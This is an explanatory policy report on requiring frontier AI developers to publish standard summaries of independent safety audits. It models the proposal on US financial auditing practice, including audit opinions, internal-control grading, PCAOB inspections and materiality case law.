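# Mandatory Disclosure After Audits of AI Developers: What a Standard Report Should Contain

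## What post-audit disclosure means for AI developers

Post-audit disclosure means publishing the result of an outside audit once it is finished. Companies listed on a stock exchange have long done this. An independent accountant examines their accounts, and investors read the accountant's conclusion alongside the figures. A similar rule for artificial intelligence would require the developer of a very capable model to let outsiders examine its safety practices, and then to publish a short standard document on what they covered and what they found. Legislators have begun to write such duties into law in Illinois and into a proposed federal statute, the FRONTIER Act.

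Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer's safety claims are true, which is the problem these duties address. If a company says that its model gives no real help to someone building a biological weapon, or that thieves could not easily copy the model, customers, investors and officials mostly have to take its word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that published information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, whether the result holds outside the test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

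Publishing more would only partly help. Some of the decisive details are dangerous to publish, and developers already withhold parts of their analysis of how an attacker could use a model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Other details concern models that a company runs only for its own staff, which the public cannot test. Much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. Developers also have a conflict of interest, since the company that sets the launch date judges whether the model is safe to launch. Brundage and colleagues argue that this puts careful developers at a disadvantage, because a less careful rival can make similar claims at lower cost.

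### Audits, criteria and frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards. An audit combines verification and evaluation. Verification determines whether a particular statement is true, such as a claim about how much computation was used to train a model. Evaluation measures something, such as how often a safeguard fails under attack.

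The auditor judges the developer against a set of criteria. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires that these criteria let the auditor reach an unambiguous opinion on whether the company satisfies each one, using evidence the auditor can get. Readers also need to know the criteria, because they learn little from a pass without knowing what it required.

Accountants can draw on a large body of settled rules, but nothing comparable exists yet for the most capable AI models. Regulation mostly requires a developer to have a safety policy, without specifying what the policy must achieve. The obvious audit criteria are therefore those in the company's own frontier AI framework, the published rules by which it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. (In most US laws and bills, catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50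 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind.) An audit against such a framework can establish that a company kept its promises, but not, by itself, that the promises were strict enough.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Most US laws identify one by computation, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations, and call it "large" if it also passes a financial threshold. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define a frontier system by capability, as one that is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. They also count a company that substantially extends somebody else's model as a developer. The choice of definition affects who would have to publish. A fixed computation threshold is easier to apply, but it still covers models that have fallen behind and could miss one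 that reaches the frontier with less computation. A capability threshold adjusts as the field advances, but someone has to measure the models' capabilities.

Readers cannot tell from the label "third-party" alone who paid for an audit, because the term is used in different ways. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) reserves it for auditors with no contract with the company and calls a hired auditor a "second party". Brundage and colleagues apply it to independent auditors who may well be under contract and paid. An auditor whom a frontier developer hires to satisfy a law would be a second party under the earlier definition and a third party under the later one.

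### Three documents

Discussion of AI transparency tends to run together three documents with different authors and different readers.

The developer writes its own claims in documents that include its framework and the system card, which it publishes with a new model to describe the model's behaviour, test results and risks. Some companies also write a risk report to explain how much danger they believe their models pose and why.

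The auditor writes the full audit report, which goes to the company's board and senior executives and, in some cases, to a regulator. Brundage and colleagues want it to set out the scope of the work, the level of assurance (how much confidence the work justifies), the conclusions with the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. Another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the key steps.

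The public summary is the short standard document for everyone else. Under the same proposal, the company could publish it with a statement from the auditor that the summary fairly represents the full report.

The consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue, which sells a service for screening job candidates. According to Costanza-Chock and colleagues, critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results, and HireVue had put the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Readers therefore could not freely check the company's account of the audit against the auditor's. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues (2022) treat it as a known weakness of auditing in general that the audited company may choose which findings to share.

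Financial reporting separates a company's claims from the check on them. Managers make assertions about the company's accounts and the controls behind them, an independent auditor examines those assertions and gives an opinion, the company publishes the result, and the law punishes false statements. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, which Goodman (2024) wrote with staff of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes financial audits as reviews of claims that management has itself certified. Managers remain answerable for the accounts because the auditor does not write them.

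Financial audits are an imperfect model for AI audits. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) contrasts financial audits, which draw on the company's public statements, with audits of algorithms, which inevitably involve private information and where the auditor may first have to work out what documents exist. This slightly overstates the difference, since accountants also inspect private ledgers and AI developers also publish claims. But readers of an accountant's opinion also have the accounts in a standard form, while readers of an AI audit summary may have only a system card in whatever format the developer chose, and so depend on the summary to learn which claims the auditor checked.

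### Who reads the summary

The likely readers face different decisions, and a summary that serves one of them may be of little use to another.

| Reader | Decision | What the reader most needs to find |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether to inspect, demand changes or open a case | Claims that failed, and anything the auditor could not examine |
| Customer | Whether to buy or build on the model, and for what uses | Whether the audit covered the version and safeguards on offer |
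| Insurer | Whether to cover AI losses, and at what price | Findings in a form that allows comparison between developers |
| Investor | Whether to put money in, and on what terms | Unresolved problems that could turn into costs or liability |
| Researcher | Which claims to retest or challenge | Criteria and methods |
| Member of the public | Whether to trust the company, and what to ask of legislators | A plain conclusion with the auditor's reservations |

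Customers probably gain the most from the summary, while a regulator that receives the full report needs it least. A hospital or a small software firm cannot examine a frontier model for itself, and Brundage and colleagues expect one shared assessment to replace many separate attempts. The shared assessment might also help a buyer show in court that it took reasonable care. Insurers have a harder task because losses from frontier AI are new, potentially catastrophic and poorly understood, so some have excluded AI harms from their policies.

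Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, put the investor's position into a formula for risk-adjusted value:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

Here E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is its standard deviation (how widely the possible outcomes spread), and λ is how much the investor dislikes risk. In a hypothetical example, an expected return of 100, a standard deviation of 40 and a λ of 0.5 give a value of 80. If a credible audit reduces the standard deviation to 20, the value rises to 90 even though the expected return has not changed. A bad finding reduces the value by lowering E(X) or raising σ(X).

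E(X) counts only the investor's own returns, so it includes harm to other people only if the company would have to pay for it. If a catastrophe hurt many people and bankrupted the developer, its shareholders would still lose no more than they had invested. A regulator is therefore needed even when investors and insurers have good information.

### How the proposal developed

The proposal grew out of concern about biased algorithms. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* describes New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, which requires independent bias audits of automated tools for hiring and promotion.

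The following year, Costanza-Chock and colleagues looked at what auditors did with their results. They identified 438 people and 189 organisations in or near the field, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten. They asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, but only seven supplied any documentation and four linked to results; several cited client confidentiality. Yet 82% of respondents thought the law should require disclosure. 42% wanted the full code, methodology and outcomes disclosed, while 39% wanted only key metrics. Most respondents were American and only 56 had ever worked on an audit, so the percentages reflect the views of people interested in auditing more than those of professional auditors.

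The argument for a legal duty does not depend on those percentages. Cathy O'Neil, the head of ORCAA, told the interviewers that she could not demand disclosure because clients would not hire her. If the law required every client to disclose, she would no longer risk losing clients over it.

The idea reached US federal policy in March 2024, when NTIA (2024) called for more transparency, independent evaluations, and consequences for companies that make unfounded claims or impose unacceptable risks. Drawing on more than 1,400 public comments, Goodman describes how disclosure and access make evaluation possible, and how evaluation then supports liability, regulation and market pressure. One idea she took from the comments is closely modeled on financial reporting. Listed companies that work with AI would assess their controls over AI risk every year, and an auditor would attest to the assessment.

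An audit alone may change little. In the 2022 survey, 65% of auditors reported that companies would not commit to fixing the problems an audit uncovered, and 80% had recommended changes that companies did not make.

In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation opposed the NTIA report's whole approach, arguing that American businesses should hire AI developers and engineers, not more auditors and lawyers, and that voluntary frameworks adapt faster than rules. The point about adaptation has some force while audit criteria are immature, since a statute could lock in a poor test for years. But a voluntary scheme would not resolve O'Neil's difficulty.

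*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of frontier models report to a limited group that excludes the general public. Developers would report training methods, computing resources and planned applications only to government. They would report risk assessments, incidents, dangerous capabilities and safeguards to government, independent experts, and other developers that contribute reports of their own. Regulators could approve independent auditors to help detect false reports.

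In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues returned the focus to audits. They proposed auditing the whole company instead of a single model or product, and giving outsiders a standard summary. The paper's contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which test developers' models. These staff know the practical obstacles to auditing, and they also have an interest in the auditing business that the paper recommends.

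### Public, regulator or both

People who support auditing AI developers disagree about whether the results should go to the public, a regulator, or both.

One argument for confidential reporting is that disclosure can cause harm. Kolt and colleagues warn that safety reports could give malicious actors useful information, expose trade secrets, damage a developer's reputation and increase its legal liability. They add that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Interviews from 2022 make this plausible. Liz O'Sullivan, the head of the audit firm Parity, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that company lawyers tend to feel safer not knowing how much their models discriminate. Making audits compulsory weakens the incentive to avoid finding out because the company can no longer refuse an audit, though it can still try to limit what the auditor examines.

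However, a regulator may not be able to use the reports it receives. Kolt and colleagues concede that recipients may lack the capacity to protect, analyse or act on them. If only the regulator sees a report, customers, insurers and investors learn nothing from it, and the public has no findings with which to put pressure on the company. In the 2022 survey, 89% of respondents agreed that companies do not act on ethical problems with AI unless they face public pressure. This is the opinion of people close to the subject rather than a measurement of company behaviour, but it is consistent with the complaints about unfixed problems.

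Other industries offer precedents for both publishing audit results and restricting access to them. Costanza-Chock and colleagues mention food safety inspections, whose results anyone can read, and the airline industry's operational safety audits, which are held in a database that only vetted parties can consult on request. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board and sometimes the regulator, and publish a summary for everyone else. Tomei and colleagues see the audit itself as the compromise, since an independent examiner can look at a developer's secrets without publishing them.

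These positions are closer than they first appear. The information that Kolt and colleagues want to keep from the public is mostly raw material, such as model architecture, evidence of weapons-related capabilities and detailed incident records. A summary of scope, assurance and conclusions needs very little of it. This makes a fairly strong case for sending the full report to a regulator and a summary to the public. The remaining question is how much the summary must contain. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* proposes that legislation require at least enough key information for a reader to understand whether the company complied with the law in question.

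## How a company's accounts are verified and the result published

A US listed company publishes its audited accounts in an annual report on Form 10-K, which it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. The largest companies have 60 days after their financial year ends to file, mid-sized ones have 75 and the rest have 90, according to Mondaq's *Simplifying The Public Company Framework*. In that time, managers finish the accounts, an outside auditor finishes checking them, and two executives certify the report.

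### How managers prepare and certify the accounts

Managers prepare a balance sheet, statements of income, cash flows and shareholders' equity, and explanatory notes. They follow US generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), a large set of rules on matters such as when a sale counts as revenue and how quickly a machine loses value.

An imaginary toolmaker makes an annual profit of $100 million and lists $40 million of unsold tools on its balance sheet. By listing them, its managers assert that the tools exist, that the company owns them, that the figure leaves nothing out, and that $40 million is a proper value under GAAP. Auditors check accounts at this level of detail. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, lists these types of assertion in its standard on internal controls, *AS 2201*, along with one more about how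 the company presents and discloses the item.

The chief executive and the chief finance officer then certify the report personally. Congress imposed this duty in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 302, each officer certifies that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no untrue or misleading statement of a material fact, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. The officers also accept responsibility for the company's controls, and certify that they have told the auditor about serious control problems and any fraud by managers. Under section 906, an officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to $1 million in fines and ten years in prison, and one who does so wilfully faces up to $5 million and twenty years.

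The words "to his or her knowledge" can excuse an officer whose subordinates deceived him. This is partly why the officers must also take responsibility for the controls. An executive who says nobody told him about a problem has to explain why the company had no working system for telling him.

Meanwhile the auditor gathers evidence. At the toolmaker, the auditor's staff would watch employees count the stock, write directly to customers to confirm what they owe, trace a sample of sales back to delivery papers, and question the estimates used to value slow-selling tools. They sample because nobody could check every transaction. They also ask managers for written statements on matters they cannot settle from documents, such as whether the managers have disclosed every control problem they know of.

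### The auditor's report, element by element

The auditor gives the result in a report whose form the PCAOB sets in its standard AS 3101. The PCAOB introduced the current form in *The Auditor's Report on an Audit of Financial Statements* (2017), which moved the opinion to the first paragraph and required auditors to disclose how long they had served the company. Clikeman, in *AS 3101* (2018), called the new form the most significant change to American audit reports in more than 70 years.

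| Element | What the auditor must include |
|---|---|
| Title and addressee | The words "Report of Independent Registered Public Accounting Firm", addressed to the shareholders and the board |
| Opinion on the Financial Statements | The company, each statement audited, the dates covered, the accounting rules applied, and the conclusion |
| Basis for Opinion | Who is responsible for what, the auditing standards followed, the kind of work done, and the auditor's duty to be independent |
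| Critical Audit Matters | The hardest judgements in the audit, or a statement that there were none |
| Signature, tenure, location and date | The firm's name, the year it began auditing the company, and where and when it issued the report |

Much of this text is identical from one company to the next. In the Basis for Opinion, auditors state that managers are responsible for the accounts, that they themselves are responsible only for the opinion, and that they planned the work to obtain "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence. The standard wording is useful because a reader who knows it will notice any departure.

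Auditors write the section on critical audit matters afresh for each company. A matter qualifies if the auditor told the board's audit committee about it, or should have, and if it relates to a material account or disclosure and required especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement. The auditor must identify the matter, explain why it was critical, describe how they dealt with it, and refer to the relevant part of the accounts. The toolmaker's auditor might choose the value of slow-selling stock, explain that it depended on a forecast of future demand, and describe testing that forecast against past sales. The PCAOB expects most audits to produce at least one critical audit matter, though it exempts the audits of some businesses, including brokers and newly listed "emerging growth companies". Researchers have tested whether investors learn anything from these passages.

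The PCAOB does not expect an auditor to reveal facts that the company has kept private, unless readers need them to understand why a matter was critical or how the auditor handled it. In those cases, the auditor can disclose them even if the company would prefer to keep them private.

An auditor can add a warning without changing the opinion. For example, an auditor who has substantial doubt that the company can stay in business adds a paragraph about it, even when the accounts are fair.

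### The four opinions

An auditor can reach four conclusions. The PCAOB's *AS 3101* covers the unqualified or "clean" opinion, and *AS 3105* covers the other three. The examples in this table follow the PCAOB's illustrations.

| Opinion | Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all material respects | The auditor did all the necessary work and found no material error |
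| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a stated matter | The auditor could not obtain audited accounts for one foreign affiliate |
| Adverse | The accounts as a whole are not fair | The company valued its property by appraisal instead of cost and left out deferred taxes |
| Disclaimer | The auditor gives no opinion | The company never counted its stock, and the auditor had no other way to check it |

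An auditor may be unable to give a clean opinion because the accounts contain a material error or because there is too little evidence to tell. A material error leads to a qualified or adverse opinion, depending on how much of the accounts it affects. Missing evidence leads to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. An auditor who believes the accounts are wrong may not use a disclaimer to avoid saying so.

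The PCAOB has strict rules on the wording of audit reports. A qualified opinion must contain "except" or "exception" and may not use "subject to", which the PCAOB considers too weak. When evidence is missing, the auditor must describe the gap in the audit report, because relying on a note written by the company would let the client describe the audit. An auditor who disclaims an opinion may not list the procedures performed, since a long list could distract readers from the lack of an opinion. The auditor also may not soften an adverse opinion or a disclaimer by praising individual items in the accounts.

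Auditors treat restrictions imposed by the client more strictly than other limits on their work. If these restrictions significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily give no opinion at all. A company therefore cannot close off part of its business and get a clean report on the rest. Under the same rule, an AI developer that withheld its most capable internal model from the auditor would risk getting no opinion on anything.

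### The separate opinion on internal controls

A company's accounts can be correct even if its controls over financial reporting are weak, so section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers to assess each year whether those controls work. Section 404(b) requires the auditors of larger companies to give their own opinion on the controls. *AS 2201* requires the auditor to use the same recognised control framework as the managers. Many companies choose the one written by COSO, a committee of accounting and finance associations. The auditor's opinion applies to a single date, normally the end of the financial year, and must warn readers that controls which worked then may stop working later.

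O'Reilly's *AU-C 265 Communicating Internal Control Related Matters Identified in an Audit* defines two kinds of control failure. The design is deficient if a necessary control is missing or would not work even when staff followed it. The operation is deficient if staff do not carry out a sound control properly or the person responsible lacks the authority or skill to do so.

Auditors then grade the failure by whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss an error and by how large the error could be. A *material weakness* leaves a reasonable possibility that the controls will not prevent or detect a material misstatement. A *significant deficiency* is less severe but still important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee the company's reporting. Anything less severe than that is a *deficiency*.

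Suppose the toolmaker requires a supervisor to match every invoice to a delivery record, and its auditor treats errors above $5 million as material. (The legal test of materiality involves more than a figure.)

| What went wrong | Largest likely error | Grade | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supervisor at one small branch skipped the check for a month | $50,000 | Deficiency | Managers, with a notice to the audit committee |
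| One division skipped it for most of the year | $3 million | Significant deficiency | Managers and the audit committee, in writing |
| Nobody in the company did it | $30 million | Material weakness | Managers and the audit committee in writing, and then the public |

The last case is a material weakness even if every invoice is correct, because the grade depends on the errors that could have occurred. The auditor also has to consider failures together, since several small gaps around the same account may add up to a material weakness. A second control can lower the grade. For example, the missing check would matter much less if head office reviewed sales closely enough to catch any error above $1 million.

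If a company has even one material weakness, the auditor cannot find its controls effective and gives an adverse opinion on them. The PCAOB lists warning signs of a material weakness, including an ineffective audit committee and any fraud by senior managers, however small. An executive who steals $10,000 hardly changes the accounts, but the theft shows that someone in charge of the controls is willing to get around them.

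Readers can easily take too much comfort from a clean opinion on controls. Auditors do not have to search for problems less severe than a material weakness, and the PCAOB forbids them to report that they found none. The public sees only material weaknesses, the most serious kind of problem. Lesser ones stay inside the company, so managers can admit to them without alarming investors, but investors cannot see whether anyone fixes them. Under the PCAOB's *AS 6115*, a company that has published a material weakness may, but need not, hire its auditor to report on whether the weakness still exists.

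The opinion on controls is probably a better model for AI audits than the opinion on accounts. A developer's safety claims are largely about whether safeguards and procedures would work under conditions that have not yet arisen, and a grading system that identified failures only after actual harm would be useless for catastrophic risk.

Fewer companies may soon need this second opinion. The requirement now generally begins at a "public float" (the market value of shares held by outside investors) of $75 million, according to Mondaq's *The SEC's Proposed Simplification Of Filer Status*. In May 2026 the SEC proposed raising the threshold to $2 billion and exempting every company for its first five years on the market. About 81% of listed companies would then be exempt, including those already exempt today, but the rest account for about 93.5% of total float. Managers would still have to make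 their own assessment, according to Mondaq's *The SEC's Three-Part Proposal In Support Of Capital Formation* (2026). The SEC could adopt the change in the first half of 2027.

The SEC partly blames the cost of regulation for the fall in the number of US companies that report to it, from 9,208 in 2009 to 5,466 in 2024. The law professor George Georgiev (2026) supports simpler categories but opposes the proposal in its current form. He argues in his comment letter that Congress designed lighter rules as temporary help for new companies, and that the SEC would make them the permanent default.

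Measuring coverage by public float makes sense when the people at risk are shareholders, because they have little money in the exempt companies. It would be a poor way to decide which AI developers need an audit, because a privately owned developer has no public float and most of the people a catastrophe would hurt own none of its shares.

### Limited assurance and restricted reports

Accountants also check things other than accounts, such as a company's greenhouse gas emissions figures. The main international standard for this work, ISAE 3000 from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, distinguishes two levels of assurance.

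For *reasonable assurance*, practitioners do enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. They state their conclusion positively, saying that in their opinion the company prepared its emissions statement properly, in all material respects, under the stated criteria. For *limited assurance*, they do less work, often questioning staff and checking whether the totals look plausible. They state their conclusion negatively, saying that nothing has come to their attention that makes them believe the statement is materially wrong.

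A practitioner who has checked very little can truthfully report that nothing came to light, and a hurried reader may mistake this for a positive finding that nothing is wrong. ISAE 3000 therefore requires the report to summarize the work done and, for limited assurance, to warn that the confidence obtained is substantially lower than under reasonable assurance.

US auditors use similar wording in "comfort letters", which they write for the banks that sell a company's new shares. For example, they may state that they know of no increase in the company's long-term debt since its last accounts. According to Legal 500's *PCAOB Proposes Update Rules Related To Auditor Comfort Letters* (2026), auditors can currently give this assurance only for dates less than 135 days after the end of the last period they audited or reviewed. In November 2026 the PCAOB proposed tying the limit to the company's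 next filing deadline instead, which could lengthen the gap to 274 days for companies that report twice a year. Even this modest assurance goes out of date, and a company's debts usually change more slowly than a frontier model and its safeguards.

Technology companies already use a pair of reports, created by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, that resembles the full audit report and public summary proposed for AI. In a *SOC 2* report, an accountant examines a service provider's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period. The Type 2 report contains managers' description of their system, their assertion about its controls, the accountant's opinion, and each test with its result. The provider shares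 the report only with customers and others who know enough to use it, because these details could mislead readers without background knowledge or help an attacker.

A *SOC 3* report is a shorter version of the SOC 2 report for general readers. It uses the same criteria and contains the accountant's opinion and the managers' assertion, but leaves out the detailed tests and results. It shows the public whether the accountant was satisfied, but customers need the SOC 2 report to see which controls failed a test without changing the overall opinion.

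The two reports show that an auditor can publish a real opinion without exposing the evidence behind it. But no general law requires a company to commission either report or publish the short one, and the company chooses which of the five subjects to include. A company with an embarrassing result can choose to share it only with its customers. A legal duty to publish would have to remove that choice.

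### Independence, the audit committee and liability

Shareholders rely on the auditor, but the company pays the auditor's fee. An auditor who gives an unfavorable opinion may lose the client, and the partner in charge of a large account may lose much of their standing in the firm. American law allows this arrangement but restricts it.

Under the SEC's independence rule, Rule 2-01 of Regulation S-X, an auditor is independent only if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would believe it capable of impartial judgement. Auditors may not own shares in the client, keep its books, make management decisions for it or accept a fee that depends on the result. The lead partner must step aside after five years, but the firm can stay indefinitely, so the audit report gives the year the firm began auditing the client.

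The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also moved the power to hire the auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, which sets the auditor's fee and approves any other work in advance. PCAOB staff interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025, and 90% of them had discussed critical audit matters with their auditors, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. But the chairs also said that informal conversations with managers still play a meaningful part in how they judge the auditor, so managers keep some influence over whether the auditor is retained.

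O'Neil complained that clients would not hire an AI auditor who insisted on disclosure. In finance, the law partly solves this problem by requiring every listed company to be audited and every auditor to issue the same form of report. A company can still change auditors, but it must disclose the change and any disagreement that led to it.

Investors can also sue the auditor. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement a company files when it sells securities to the public, including any annual report incorporated into it. If the audited accounts in it contain a material misstatement, buyers can sue the auditor without proving intent to deceive. The auditor can avoid liability by proving that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the accounts were true. Rule 10b-5, under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, applies more widely but is much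 harder to use. An investor must show that the auditor itself made a materially false statement, knowingly or (in most courts) recklessly, and that the investor relied on it and lost money because of it.

Both remedies compensate people who bought or sold securities. Someone who was injured after an AI developer published a false audit summary, but who never traded its shares, would get nothing from either.

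### Who inspects the auditors

The PCAOB registers audit firms, sets their standards, inspects their work and disciplines them. Most of its money comes from a compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers, so it does not have to win business from the firms it inspects. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*.

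Inspectors examine the audit firm as a whole, including its leadership, training and pay, and then review individual audits (Mondaq, *What Directors Should Be Asking About The Audit And The Auditors Now*). They publish the most serious findings in Part I.A of each inspection report. A finding there means that the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it, but not necessarily that the accounts were wrong. The PCAOB (2026) includes this caution in its report on Deloitte, where it found such problems in three of 64 audits.

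The latest results for the six largest firms came out on August 13, 2026. The table gives the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A finding, from Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, which audit companies worth about 80% of the US stock market.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
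| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| **Big Four combined** | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so these percentages do not estimate how often auditors fail in general. Smaller firms tend to do worse. The PCAOB reported a 2024 rate of 39% across all the firms it inspected, and inspectors faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

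George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, doubts that the Big Four improved as much as the figures suggest. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%, and puts the odds of a fall from 20% to 8% by chance at 1 in 14,000. In a confidential process, a firm sees its draft report, has 30 days to contest the findings before the board, and can afterwards ask the SEC to review them. Kramer suspects that firms persuaded the board to remove some findings, though he admits that this is speculation. He notes that the four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date.

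His statistics rule out chance in the selection of audits, but they cannot show whether auditing improved, inspectors became more lenient, or inspectors chose different kinds of audits. His trend also starts in 2022, when the rate was already high. Thomson Reuters gives a Big Four rate of 12% for 2020 and 16% for 2021, so 8% is the lowest rate in recent years but less unusual than a comparison with 26% suggests. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Nobody outside the PCAOB, the SEC and the firms can tell which explanation is right.

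The suspicion has grown because the inspector is under pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. In January 2026 the SEC (2026) appointed a new chairman and three other new members to the five-person board. The chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had worked at EY for forty years. Kramer wants confirmation that Logothetis took no part in any challenge by EY, but offers no evidence that he did. The SEC (2026) also cut the PCAOB's budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million.

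The PCAOB's new board is reconsidering how it inspects audit firms and what it publishes about them, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). Before the new members arrived, the PCAOB had postponed a new standard on how firms manage the quality of their work. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the new board has since proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls.

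### What frontier AI lacks

In a clean opinion, the auditor states that the toolmaker's accounts are fair under GAAP, which the toolmaker did not write. A clean opinion on another company means roughly the same thing because the auditor applies the same rules. Readers could not compare clean opinions on two AI developers this way as long as auditors judge each developer against its own frontier AI framework, because one may have promised far less than the other.

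Accounts also have a common unit, the dollar, so an auditor can add an error in stock to an error in sales, compare the total with a threshold, and tell readers how far profit was overstated. Findings from an AI audit have no common unit, so they cannot be added into one figure. An auditor might learn that attackers defeat a safeguard in 3% of attempts, that twelve former employees can still reach the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and that testers had four days instead of the planned ten. The grades used for control failures depend less on a common unit, but they still rest on the size of a possible error in dollars. An AI auditor would have to judge how likely and how severe the harm might be instead.

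No organization yet inspects the work of AI auditors as the PCAOB inspects that of accountants. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that a quarter of the Big Four audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, even though the profession has settled rules, legal liability and decades of practice. Readers could not have detected the problem, because an audit report uses the same standard wording whether or not enough work supports it. AI auditors will use newer methods and looser criteria, so their early reports are likely to contain at least as many unsupported conclusions, which would go unnoticed without inspections.

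## Materiality: deciding what is important enough to report

When accountants call a company's accounts fair "in all material respects", they allow for small errors. A fact is material if it is important enough that the company must get it right and, where a rule requires disclosure, report it. AI auditors will need a similar test, because over weeks inside a developer they will find more missed deadlines, untidy records and failed tests than a short public summary can list. The American test is whether a fact is important to investors, which suits an audit of accounts better than an audit of catastrophic risk.

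### The reasonable investor

The modern definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). In 1969 National Industries owned 34% of TSC and wanted the rest. TSC's shareholders approved the deal after the two companies sent them a joint statement recommending it. One shareholder sued over what the companies had left out, including that National's president chaired TSC's board. They had also left out a letter from the investment bank, which had called the terms fair but valued the warrants that made up part of the payment at $3.50 each, when their market price was $5.25. An appeals court calculated that the lower value cut the premium on TSC's common stock from 22% to 2%.

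The appeals court ruled for the shareholder, holding that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because managers who feared being sued over minor omissions could "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available, but it need not change the vote.

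Because the companies had already told shareholders about the 34% stake and about National's five nominees on TSC's ten-member board, the Court would not treat the missing detail about the chairman as obviously material. If the companies had hidden the stake and the nominees, the Court added, the statement would have been misleading as a matter of law. An AI auditor would likewise have to compare each finding with what the developer has already published. Finding that a safeguard fails in 3% of attacks adds nothing new if the system card gives that figure, but it is important if the developer called the safeguard robust in the card.

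In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how to judge the materiality of events that may never happen. Basic, which made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although its managers had been in contact with the eventual buyer since 1976. Shareholders who sold after the first denial missed the buyer's offer of $46 a share. Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the parties agree on price and structure. The Court disagreed and approved a test from an earlier case that weighs the probability of the event against its magnitude for the company. Board resolutions and instructions to bankers would be evidence of probability, while the size of the two companies and the likely premium would indicate magnitude.

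Basic had also argued that a fixed line is easy to follow and keeps delicate talks secret. The Court answered that a rule that depends on any single fact will cover too much or too little, and that a need for secrecy does not affect whether investors would care about the information. The point about secrecy applies well to AI, so the auditor should decide whether a finding is material before anyone decides which details are too dangerous to publish.

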